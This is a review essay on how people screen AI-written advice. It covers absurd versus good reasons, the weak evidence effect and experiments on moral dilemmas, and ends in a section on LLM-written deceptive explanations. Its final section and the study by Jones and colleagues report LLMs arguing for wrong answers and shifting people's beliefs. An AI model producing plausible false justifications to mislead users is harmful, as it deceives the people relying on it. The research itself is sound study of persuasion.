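# How people screen low-quality AI advice: absurd reasons, past errors and what gets through

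## What does it mean to check advice, and how do experiments measure it?

Advice-taking is how people use someone else's opinion when they form a judgment or choose what to do. Psychologists have studied it in laboratories for decades, at first with human advisers and later with algorithms. Many of the newer experiments use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of this research measures how much advice changes people's judgments or choices. A narrower and more recent part studies screening, which covers what people look at before they follow advice and which errors they miss.

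In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had an LLM write advice for each side of an everyday dilemma. Someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that a stranger online would pay $300. The advice for breaking the promise says that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades or education, and that the uncle will likely understand. The advice for keeping it appeals to trust, integrity and the uncle's gratitude.

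A person reading such advice could check the recommendation, meaning the option the adviser endorses, by asking whether selling to the stranger is right. They could check the justification, meaning the reasons given for that option, by asking whether the uncle would really understand and whether $100 outweighs a promise. Or they could check the adviser, by asking whether this chatbot has given sensible advice before. These checks can give different results, because a sound recommendation can come with silly reasons, and an adviser with a very poor track record can still make a good point.

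### Deference, reasons and defeaters

Deference means adopting a view because the adviser endorses it. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who teaches that there are more than four phases of matter. The listeners have not verified that a Bose–Einstein condensate exists, but they believe it does because the physicist seems to know the subject. People can also judge an adviser's reasons for themselves. In another of their examples, a friend advises against a flashy downhill mountain bike and reminds the buyer that the bike is for a flat, paved, five-mile ride to work. The buyer can now see the mistake, and would see it just as well if the reminder came from someone untrustworthy.

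Many real cases probably lie in between. Under partial deference, the adviser's endorsement is one piece of evidence among others, as when the buyer drops the mountain bike partly because of the commute and partly because this friend has good judgment. (Some philosophers use "deference" only for cases where the adviser's word overrides everything else.) Experimenters can't distinguish these cases by looking only at what the person chose. A seller who reads the advice and takes the $300 may have weighed the money against the promise, or may have taken the chatbot's word for it.

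A person can also read a justification only for signs that something has gone wrong, without judging its merits. Philosophers call such a sign a defeater, meaning something that cancels or weakens a person's grounds for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two main types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, Mary believes there is a sheep in the field until the owner tells her there are none. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief but leaves open whether it is true. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns from the superintendent that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer good evidence that they are.

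In the laptop case, learning that the online buyer is a fraudster would rebut the advice to sell online. Finding that the chatbot's reasons are about a bicycle would instead undercut the advice, because the reader would lose a reason to trust it but gain no reason to think that selling online is wrong. Someone who looks at advice only long enough to see whether it contains a defeater of either kind is checking for obvious wrongness. Landes and colleagues call the resulting rule, to defer unless a red flag turns up, "seems good enough".

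Psychologists make a related distinction between central and peripheral cues. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. People on the central route think through the arguments and relate them to what they already know about the issue. People on the peripheral route rely on a simpler cue, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and a person's place on it depends on motivation and ability. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students in an exam. One has studied and works out each answer. The other has not studied and tries "b" because "a" is seldom correct and "c" has come up twice already. The second student may be thinking quite hard about which letter to choose, but not about the question itself.

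So readers don't always process a justification by the central route. They may take four fluent sentences as a sign of competence without weighing what the sentences say. The route matters even when both routes lead to the same answer, because on Petty and Cacioppo's account, attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to counterarguments.

### The judge-adviser experiment

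The standard design for studying how people use advice is the judge-adviser system, in which the "judge" is the person who has to decide. The judge answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again, either keeping the first answer or changing it. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies of advice in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that the typical laboratory experiment uses numerical questions and an anonymous peer as the adviser, and takes minutes.

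With numerical answers, researchers can express the adviser's influence as a single figure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a judge guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an adviser says 700 km, and the judge settles on 500 km. The weight is (500 − 400) / (700 − 400), or about 0.33, because the judge moved a third of the way to the adviser's figure. People move about this far on average in estimation tasks, according to Kämmer and colleagues, who found weaker evidence that people discount advice when choosing between options.

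A weight of 0 means that the judge kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which applies the formula to AI advisers, notes that other values are possible. If the judge ends at 370 km, the weight is −0.1. Such a move away from the advice is called a backfire. Researchers commonly set negative weights to zero before averaging, which hides backfires. The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the adviser had said 410 km, a final answer of 430 km would give a weight of 3, even though the answer changed by only 30 km.

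Asking participants for a first answer can also affect how much the advice influences them. Several of the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed found that people who had not made their own estimate ended up closer to the adviser's. An experiment that skips the first answer may therefore find more influence than one that asks for it. It may well be more realistic too, since people often ask a chatbot before they have any view. Other details of the procedure matter too. In the AI version of the design in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted in its explanation, to ensure that they read carefully. This is sensible for many purposes, but it rules out some of the carelessness that researchers studying checking would want to observe.

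These measures show only whether people's answers shifted. To find out what people were responding to, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same. For example, two groups can read the same text, one believing that ChatGPT wrote it and the other that a philosopher did. If their answers differ, the adviser's identity matters. Researchers can test the effect of a track record by first showing one group a series of bad advice, and the effect of reasons by removing the justification but keeping the recommendation. In each case, they infer from the pattern of answers whether people checked the advice.

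### Choices, sliders and chance

The weight formula does not work for a yes-or-no question, but researchers can give different groups opposite advice and compare their answers. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. They did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Of those who read an argued recommendation from ChatGPT to push, 70% judged pushing right, compared with 27% of those who read an argued recommendation against it. Because the advice was randomly assigned, the gap of 43 percentage points measures its influence on the groups, but it cannot show which individuals would have answered differently without the advice.

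Landes and colleagues instead used a slider running from −50 (the selfish option, selling online) to 50 (the altruistic option, keeping the promise). In their first study, people used it once, after the advice. In the other two, they used it before and after, which let the researchers measure how far each person moved. A slider can detect shifts that a yes-or-no question would miss, but some of those shifts would make no difference to what anyone does. For example, a person who moves from 30 to 15 still thinks the uncle should get the laptop.

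When a question has two options and one right answer, experiments can also measure the persuasion rate, which is the share of cases in which a person ends up choosing the answer the adviser argued for. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100%. The students then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. For the last conversation, the researchers picked a question on which the student was unsure, and the LLM always argued against the student's first answer.

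Unsure people sometimes change their answers even when advice has no effect on them. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the persuasion rate with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence as a fraction. Under this formula, someone who is certain (c = 1) would never switch by chance, someone with no idea (c = 0) would switch half the time, and someone who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time. The average baseline on the last question was also 40%, so a persuasion rate of 45% there would be barely better than chance. But the baseline is an assumption about how people guess. If unsure people tend to keep their first answer, the true rate of switching without advice is below 40%, and the formula understates the advice's effect. Researchers could measure that rate directly by having a group answer twice without advice.

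The same experiments also measure confidence, which can change even when the choice doesn't. The researchers score confidence in the adviser's answer as positive and confidence in the opposite answer as negative, then halve the difference between the scores before and after the advice. For example, if a student is 20% confident in A and then 60% confident in B after an LLM argues for B, the score goes from −20 to +60, which counts as a shift of 40 points.

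### Trust ratings and changed answers

Most experiments ask people how much they trust the adviser, which is easier than measuring what they do with its advice but doesn't measure the same thing. In the usual terminology, set out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), trust is a subjective attitude and reliance is observable behaviour, and more of one does not necessarily bring more of the other. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, complained of AI's made-up facts and shallow reasoning ("It's terrible at math") but used it anyway, because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

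Experiments also show a split between how people rate advice and how much it influences them. In the footbridge study, people who followed advice that came with an argument rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.79 out of 6, against 3.19 for an unnamed "moral adviser". Yet Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference in moral judgments between people who had read advice from the two sources. The followers also rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible than the moral adviser's, although the wording was identical. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people rationalised their decisions afterwards. If they are right, ratings given after a decision are weak evidence of why people made it.

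Trust and behaviour may still be related, but each study needs to test the link. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, tested whether the trust people reported after one problem predicted their switching to the AI's answer on the next. Records of real chats are little help with such tests, because they contain what users typed next but mostly not what they believed or went on to do (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). If a user types "thanks" and then looks the answer up, the record will usually not show the check.

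Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgment or a feasible check would have done better, so following advice is not a mistake in itself. To count cases of overreliance, researchers need to know the right answer. Physics questions have one, but the laptop case has no agreed answer, so studies of moral advice can measure how much the advice shifts people's judgments but have no comparable way to count errors.

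### Interactions and missing differences

Many of the central claims about checking are that advice had an effect and that this effect did or did not depend on something else. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advice moves people 20 points on the slider if the adviser has done well so far and 8 points if it has done badly. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 12 points. To establish an interaction, researchers have to test that difference directly. Finding a significant effect in one group and none in the other is not enough.

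In the second study by Landes and colleagues, people gave answers before and after reading either an altruistic or a selfish text. If advice works at all, the altruistic text should move answers one way and the selfish text should move them the other way, or at least less far. This difference is an interaction between the direction of the advice and time. The study tested whether the difference depended on how good the adviser had been earlier, which required a three-way interaction.

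When such a test comes out non-significant, the data are compatible with no difference, but usually with some difference too. In the footbridge study, 70% of people judged that pushing was right when ChatGPT argued for it, and 77% did when ChatGPT recommended it without an argument. Krügel and colleagues report this gap as non-significant (p = 0.19). If the 346 people were split about evenly, a rough 95% interval runs from the version without an argument persuading 2 percentage points fewer people to persuading 16 points more. That makes a large advantage for the argued version unlikely, but it does not show that the two versions were equally persuasive.

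How much a null result can rule out depends largely on the size of the study. Landes and colleagues planned their second study to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-part interaction if it was as large as they assumed. A study like that would miss a real effect of that size one time in five, and a smaller effect more often. To show that two kinds of advice are equally persuasive for practical purposes, a researcher has to specify the smallest difference that would matter and collect enough data to rule it out.

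## Do people follow AI advice because of the reasons it gives?

When a chatbot recommends something and explains why, either the recommendation or the reasons could change a person's mind. Experimenters can separate the two effects by keeping the recommendation and removing the reasons or making them worse. People might also follow advice because of who they think wrote it, and Landes and colleagues tested that possibility first.

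### The same advice under two names

In their Study 1, 189 participants in the UK each read six everyday dilemmas, such as the laptop sale or whether to skip a birthday party for a concert by a favourite band. Four sentences of advice followed each dilemma. The advice always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for others. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants read that it came from ChatGPT, and the rest read that it came from Frederick Shields, supposedly a philosopher with a PhD.

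The two kinds of advice left people's answers about 13 points apart on the 100-point slider, and the adviser's name made no detectable difference. But with only 189 participants, the study could have missed a real difference between the names. The effect of the advice differed by only about 2 points between them, but the published statistics imply a rough 95% interval running from 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other. The adviser's name also made no significant difference in the footbridge study by Krügel and colleagues, which had 1,269 participants. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human moral advisers in any of four studies.

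Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 versus 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy too. Their ratings of the advice itself depended heavily on what it recommended, but not on which adviser it was attributed to. The altruistic texts averaged 79 out of 100 and the selfish ones 39. So participants thought the selfish texts were fairly poor advice, yet Landes and colleagues later used those texts as their examples of good reasons.

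### Good reasons, filler and absurd reasons

Study 3 had 663 participants and used the laptop sale and a dilemma about a used car. These were two of the three dilemmas in which advice labelled as ChatGPT's had made a significant difference in Study 1. Study 3 therefore tested cases in which advice was already likely to work.

Participants first answered one of the two dilemmas, mixed in with five others. They then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o instructed to be very useful and convincing. They typed in two problems that someone might face, and AdviceAI replied to each. They also read its advice on one of the other five dilemmas. After these three helpful answers, they saw the first dilemma again, with a recommendation to take the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had prepared three versions of this recommendation in advance.

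One group read the selfish text from Study 1, which gave as reasons that the $100 would be useful and the uncle would understand. A second group read advice to "pursue the choice where you sell the laptop for more money" with no reasons, followed by a restatement of the uncle's $200 offer and the website where the laptop might sell for $300, which made the text about as long as the others. The third group read that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, that the seller's phone might start printing money, that aliens scan the internet for fair laptop sales and might abduct the seller as a reward, and that fortune-telling squirrels predict the seller will become a legend among electronics.

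People's answers moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option after the filler text, and 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise, after the absurd text. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it. They found no significant difference between good reasons and filler. The average answer across those two groups fell from 25.3 before the advice to 16.9 after it.

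Landes and colleagues write that advice with good reasons was "just as persuasive" as advice without them, but their data can't support a claim that strong. The two groups together shifted by an average of 8.4 points, and the group that read filler shifted by 6.9. If the groups were about the same size, people who read good reasons shifted by about 10 points, or about 3 more than the filler group. A rough 95% interval for this advantage, calculated from the reported test statistics, runs from −1 to 7 points, so the reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 6 points, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of the filler version.

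The reasons also limit what the comparison can show. People in Study 1 had a low opinion of the selfish advice. The main fact in its favour, the $100 difference, was already in the dilemma, and the filler repeated it. A chatbot that pointed out something the reader had overlooked might well persuade more people than one that mentions "future tech upgrades".

### The argument for "seems good enough"

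Landes and colleagues suggest that people take the AI's word for it after checking the text for red flags, because the results count against three other explanations. If people deferred because they thought highly of the adviser, the philosopher's name should have helped in Study 1 and a run of silly answers should have hurt the chatbot in Study 2, but neither had a detectable effect. If people were convinced by the reasons, good reasons should have beaten filler. If people followed any recommendation blindly, an absurd reason about squirrels should have made no difference. Landes and colleagues compare this to how people read AI-written code or a tricky but unimportant email, closely enough to see that it won't obviously go wrong but not closely enough to judge whether it will work.

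The step about reasons is weak. The null result is imprecise, and even equal average shifts would not show that people ignored the reasons. One person might read that the uncle will understand, agree, and shift further than after a bare recommendation. Another might think the uncle would be hurt, and not shift at all. Both have judged the reason on its merits, but their reactions cancel out in the average. If this happened, individual shifts should vary more after good reasons than after filler. Landes and colleagues have put their data online, so this should be easy to check.

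Participants rated the recommendation as better justified when it came with good reasons than with filler, and said good reasons made them rethink their answer more. But they mostly said that the AI had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change. Landes and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about advice have little to do with how much it influences them, as long as the advice is minimally competent.

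An earlier trolley-problem experiment by Krügel and colleagues, summarised in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, also gives reason to doubt such reports. In that experiment, 80% of participants said that the advice had not influenced them, but the answers participants said they would have given without the advice also tended to agree with it. Still, people who read the good reasons may really have reconsidered more without changing their answers much.

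### The footbridge with and without an argument

Krügel and colleagues removed the reasons more completely, with no filler in their place. In December 2022, just after its release, ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and they took one answer for and one against. In each, the recommendation was a single sentence, separate from the several sentences of argument, so they could delete the argument and keep the recommendation word for word. In May 2023, participants in the US read one of the two answers, with or without its argument and attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor, and then judged the footbridge case. The table shows the percentage in each group who judged it right to push the stranger.

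| Named adviser | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Under both names, the recommendation was at least as effective without an argument as with one. Averaged over the two names, the gap was 50 points with an argument and about 57 without. If the groups were of similar size, a rough 95% interval allows the argument to have widened the gap by at most about 3 points. This null result therefore rules out a much wider range of effects than the one in Study 3 of Landes and colleagues. At least for this dilemma and these arguments, the reasons contributed almost nothing to a very large effect.

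The arguments were a few sentences from a 2022 chatbot about one of the most discussed dilemmas in philosophy, and today's models would probably write better ones. But participants did notice them. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility, on a scale from 0 to 6, at 4.31 with an argument and 3.49 without one. As in the laptop study, people thought better of advice that came with reasons but were no more likely to follow it.

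Krügel and colleagues attribute this to the distress of choosing between two bad options. They argue that any recommendation offers a way to get the choice over with, and that people justify their answer to themselves afterwards. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), is more cautious than the preprint and suggests only that people may take advice because it spares them a hard choice.

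This explanation fits the footbridge case better than the laptop case, where nobody dies and the average participant in Study 3 already leaned towards keeping the promise. Yet a recommendation without reasons still moved people there. If people only wanted a way out, an absurd text should also have provided one. Perhaps it did not because people couldn't tell themselves that the text about squirrels gave them a good reason. Both explanations could then be true, and people would defer to escape the dilemma unless they noticed a red flag. Wolff also thinks that people use AI advice to save effort on moral decisions, which is close to both views. Asking people how torn they feel before they see any advice could help tell the explanations apart. If people defer to escape a dilemma, a recommendation without reasons should work mainly on those who are very torn.

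### Empty reasons at the copying machine

The idea that people respond to the presence of a reason, whatever its content, is much older than chatbots. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, reported an experiment with 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go first, giving some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush").

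When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed to the request without a reason, 93% agreed after the empty reason and 94% after the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing when a request comes with any reason, but consider the reason itself when the favour is inconvenient.

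The groups were so small that the famous jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between 9 people out of 15 and 14 out of 15. For large favours, the real reason's advantage did not reach the usual threshold for significance. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses. A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that agreement depended on what kind of reason people heard, which suggests they were listening.

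Langer's result also differs slightly from the newer ones. At the copying machine, an empty reason worked better than no reason. The filler text in Study 3 of Landes and colleagues is arguably an empty reason too, because it looks like an explanation but explains nothing. It worked about as well as good reasons, which is roughly what Langer and colleagues would have predicted for a decision with no consequences for the reader. But the bare recommendation in the footbridge study did not even look like an explanation, and it still had its full effect. Perhaps people expect a reason from a stranger who wants a favour, but not from an adviser.

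### Where reasons do make a difference

Two studies from 2023 made similar comparisons using questions with right answers. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people in the US to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then called each statement true or false, with half of its verdicts wrong, and people rated the statements again. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw an implausible explanation, which might be about cats when the statement was about humans, support the opposite conclusion or contain nothing definite, while a third saw a plausible explanation by ChatGPT.

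Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards a verdict given without an explanation, 60% towards one with an implausible explanation and 69% towards one with a plausible explanation. So most of the influence came from the verdict alone, as Sergeeva and colleagues stress. Although 29% of the people who got implausible explanations complained that the answers did not match the questions, these explanations did not backfire as the squirrel ones did, possibly because they were bad but not bizarre.

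Plausible explanations still mattered more than the study's title suggests. About 24% of people switched sides, or took a side after having none, when the AI gave only a verdict, compared with 35% when it added a plausible explanation. The difference was clearest when the AI was wrong. It gave wrong verdicts on five statements, and most people had initially been right about three of them. A verdict alone overturned none of those three majorities, a verdict with an implausible explanation overturned one, and a verdict with a plausible explanation overturned all three.

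The other study, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), gave 118 Berkeley students multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects and collected 2,828 answers. For each question, the students estimated how likely each option was to be correct, saw a GPT-3.5 model's answer, revised their estimates and then learned the correct answer. Zhang adapted the weight on advice to these estimates. For example, a student who raises the advised option from 25% to 50% has moved a third of the way to 100%, so the weight is 0.33.

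The average weight was 0.37. Among students who believed the adviser was a chatbot, a written justification raised it by about 0.06, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.17, so the study is inconclusive about average influence. Zhang calculated that detecting an effect of this size would take about four times as many students.

In Zhang's exploratory analysis, students who saw justifications gave more weight to correct advice than to incorrect advice, while students who saw only the answers showed no significant difference. If that holds up, reasons can help people decide which advice to follow, even when they don't change how much advice influences people on average. Studies of moral dilemmas would miss this because they have no agreed answers for telling good advice from bad.

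This seems to conflict with the health study, in which plausible explanations made wrong verdicts more persuasive. But the two studies produced their explanations differently. Zhang's model worked out an answer to the question, so when the answer was wrong, the mistake may have been visible in the working. Sergeeva and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for both sides and showed people one of the arguments. An explanation written to defend a given answer may contain no visible mistake, even if the answer is wrong.

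Jones and colleagues found the largest advantage for advice that comes with more than a bare answer. In their third experiment, with 420 students, the LLM's last task was always to argue against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of. It persuaded 42% of students in conversation, compared with 17% when a one-line message stated the wrong answer. The reasons may not explain the whole difference, because in a conversation the LLM can also respond to objections and keep up the pressure. No group read a fixed written argument, which would have isolated the effect of the reasons. The students' confidence may also matter, because someone who is 95% sure of an answer will probably want to hear why it is wrong, while a person who is torn about the footbridge, or only mildly in favour of the uncle, has little reason to resist a bare recommendation.

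## Why can an absurd reason push people the other way?

The laptop advice about aliens and fortune-telling squirrels recommended selling online, but it moved people 6.9 points towards keeping the promise. This is odd, because readers who found the reason worthless should have ignored the advice and stayed where they were. The shift was about as large as the one in Study 2 by Landes and colleagues, where sensible altruistic advice from an AI that had been helpful so far moved answers by about 6 points.

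### Weak reasons as a sign that better ones are missing

Psychologists found similar reversals long before chatbots. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman named the weak evidence effect in 2011. In one question, they asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of US cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 (quoted in Brown University, 2011). People who first read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buyers of such cars gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about the credit. Yet others who judged the credit on its own thought it made the outcome more likely.

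People were also asked how likely Republicans were to win the House of Representatives in 2010. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports in NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013) that people who read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate rated the likelihood at 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for people who had not read this. The effect also appeared when people chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if the prediction came true. Those who had read weak supporting evidence were less willing to gamble.

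One explanation is that people take a weak reason as a sign that no strong one exists. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students whether a university should admit a fictional applicant, James, to study maths. When James's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and did his best to look smart, the students became less keen to admit him. The same remark from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect. The remark helped James when it followed the teacher's strong praise for his mathematics.

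Harris and colleagues argue that the students were responding to what the teacher left out. A teacher who knows that James is good at maths would almost certainly mention it, so leaving it out counts against him. The tutor might not know whether he is, so the tutor's silence is weaker evidence. Silence should lower belief in a claim when the source is more likely to stay silent if the claim is false than if it is true. Harris and colleagues call this inference an implicit argument from ignorance in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013).

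The same reasoning can apply to an adviser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who has heard a recommendation thinks it equally likely to be right or wrong. The adviser always gives the best reason it can find. It fails to find a sound one 10% of the time when the recommended option is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, and then gives an absurd one. Out of 100 right recommendations, 10 will come with an absurd reason, and out of 100 wrong ones, 50 will. So only 10 of the 60 recommendations with absurd reasons are right:

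P(right, given an absurd reason) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

The absurd reason has lowered the probability from 50% to about 17%, and the person has reasoned correctly. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) makes a similar point about science, where weak evidence can lower a fully rational observer's belief if researchers report their results selectively.

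Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this idea with a game in which everyone could see how strong the evidence was. The 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. A contestant who would profit from the answer "longer" could see all the sticks and showed them one. Taken at face value, a six-inch stick slightly favours "longer". But if the contestant showed the longest stick, none of the others is longer than six inches, and the average is probably below five. For other participants, the contestant wanted the answer "shorter" instead.

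Participants had already said which stick they expected a contestant to show. Among the 67% who expected the strongest evidence, a weak stick backfired, and their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so the stick hardly moved them. We would expect this difference if people were making the inference. But Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game.

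Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman's second experiment ruled out this explanation for their own results, according to their abstract, reproduced in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*. They think people concentrate on the weak cause they have just read about and forget the others. Someone who reads about a $250 tax credit thinks about whether $250 would sell many cars, rather than about petrol prices or better batteries. Both explanations could be right, since an advocate chose what to reveal in the stick game but not in the questions about cars and elections.

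### Does this explain the squirrels?

The inference from missing reasons fits the laptop case badly. The students could not see how good James was at maths, so they had to guess from what his teacher wrote. But anyone who has read the laptop dilemma already knows a good reason to sell online, the extra $100, so the AI's reason about squirrels can hardly convince them that there is none. At most, they might conclude that the AI did not think $100 was enough.

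The inference also depends on the adviser looking for good reasons. Suppose that AdviceAI, the chatbot in the experiment, breaks down on half of all questions and then gives an absurd reason whether its recommendation is right or wrong. The rest of the time, it works as in the example above. Out of 100 right recommendations, 55 now come with an absurd reason (50 from breakdowns and 5 from failed searches). Out of 100 wrong ones, 75 do. The probability that a recommendation with an absurd reason is right falls only from 50% to 55/130, or about 42%. If AdviceAI always broke down, right and wrong recommendations would be equally likely to come with an absurd reason, so the probability would stay at 50%.

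A reason involving phones that print money looks much more like the output of a broken chatbot than the best argument a working one could find. A reader who thinks so should ignore AdviceAI, just as they would ignore the tutor who barely knows James. That would explain why the absurd text did not persuade people to sell the laptop online, but not why they moved the other way.

### Other explanations

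Landes and colleagues point to research suggesting that people give negative information more weight than positive information. This could explain the reversal only if readers counted the silliness of the text against selling online, and not just against AdviceAI. Landes and colleagues also suggest that the absurd reasons showed readers that the AI was unreliable in that case, but that alone would only return people to their original view.

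Some readers may have moved away from the recommendation because they didn't want to side with an adviser that had just made a ridiculous argument. The cover story may have encouraged this. Participants thought they were helping to test AdviceAI, and moving the slider away from its recommendation was one way to register that its answer was terrible. Participants did rate AdviceAI's trustworthiness and quality lowest after the absurd text, but we would expect the same under most of the other explanations.

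Others may have read the text as a joke. If a friend told you to sell the laptop to a stranger because squirrels will make you a legend, you would probably take it as sarcasm and as a hint to keep your promise. The text would then be an argument for the uncle, so moving towards him would be a normal response to advice.

The three helpful answers that AdviceAI gave first may also have made the absurd one look worse. In one older model of belief change, people compare an argument with a minimum acceptable strength, and an argument that falls short moves them away from the position it supports. Good earlier answers could have raised that minimum. Barnett and colleagues also fitted this model to their stick-game data, and it fit only slightly worse than their own. The two models' fit scores differed by about 3, and each had a standard error of about 9, so the data do not rule out this kind of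 contrast.

Another possible explanation is that people average reasons instead of adding them up. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) showed German participants an interview with a politician who supported rerouting a railway line. Support was 3.75 out of 5 when the politician said only that the new route would save half an hour, and 3.47 when the politician also said that the line would be less curvy, quieter and smoother. In another of their experiments, three weak arguments strengthened the case for renovating a cultural centre, possibly because people did not find them very weak. A reader who averages might think the $100 is a decent reason to sell the laptop, but find the overall case weaker once the reasons about aliens and squirrels are added. Unlike a simple loss of trust, averaging could move someone past their starting point. But it does not easily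 explain why James's punctuality helped him when it was mentioned after strong praise, since it should have lowered the average.

Recoil and sarcasm seem to me the most likely of these causes, because both depend on the text being ridiculous, not just weak. They would also fit the health study by Sergeeva and colleagues, where bad but unfunny explanations did not backfire. But no one has tested either cause on this advice.

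### What the experiment leaves open

The absurd text clearly worked worse than filler. The two groups ended up about 14 points further apart than they began, with a rough 95% interval of 10 to 18 calculated from the published statistics. It is less certain that the absurd text backfired, because Landes and colleagues had no group that answered twice without reading any advice, so they can't tell how much answers change on their own. If people tend to move 7 points towards keeping the promise when they see the dilemma again, the absurd text had no effect and the filler recommendation had twice the effect it appeared to have.

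People could plausibly drift towards keeping the promise on a second reading, because they feel worse about letting the uncle down or want to look good to the researchers, but there is no particular evidence of this. The absurd advice was also always selfish and covered only two dilemmas. The average participant already leaned towards the altruistic option, so the advice may have hardened an existing view. Absurd advice to keep the promise might not push anyone towards breaking it. The backfire was also not a preregistered prediction.

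A better experiment would include a group that gets no advice and would give absurd advice in both directions. If absurd altruistic advice also moved people towards keeping the promise, the cause would be drift and not backfire. Further groups could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasons must be missing | Tell people that the AI picked its reasons at random | The backfire disappears |
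| Negative information weighs more | Add a sound reason to the absurd ones | The backfire shrinks but may remain |
| Recoil from the adviser | Let people criticise the AI before they answer again | The backfire shrinks |
| The text is a joke | Use dull nonsense that nobody would find funny | The backfire disappears |
| Contrast with good answers | Leave out the three helpful answers | The backfire shrinks |

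With about 220 people per group, as in Study 3, such an experiment would probably detect a 7-point backfire disappearing completely, but it would often miss one shrinking by half. Testing the explanations under which the backfire only shrinks would therefore require larger groups.

### Reasons that are false but plausible

Wrong AI advice more often comes with a plausible reason than an absurd one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied plausible reasons with 589 people in the US in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change the rating. The AI explained its verdicts in half of the design and gave only the verdicts in the other half.

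GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because" for each headline. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it defends the wrong verdict. They kept explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words, so the experiment tests the effect of fairly good deceptive explanations. The table gives people's average belief in the headlines after the AI's feedback, calculated from the published regression.

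| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

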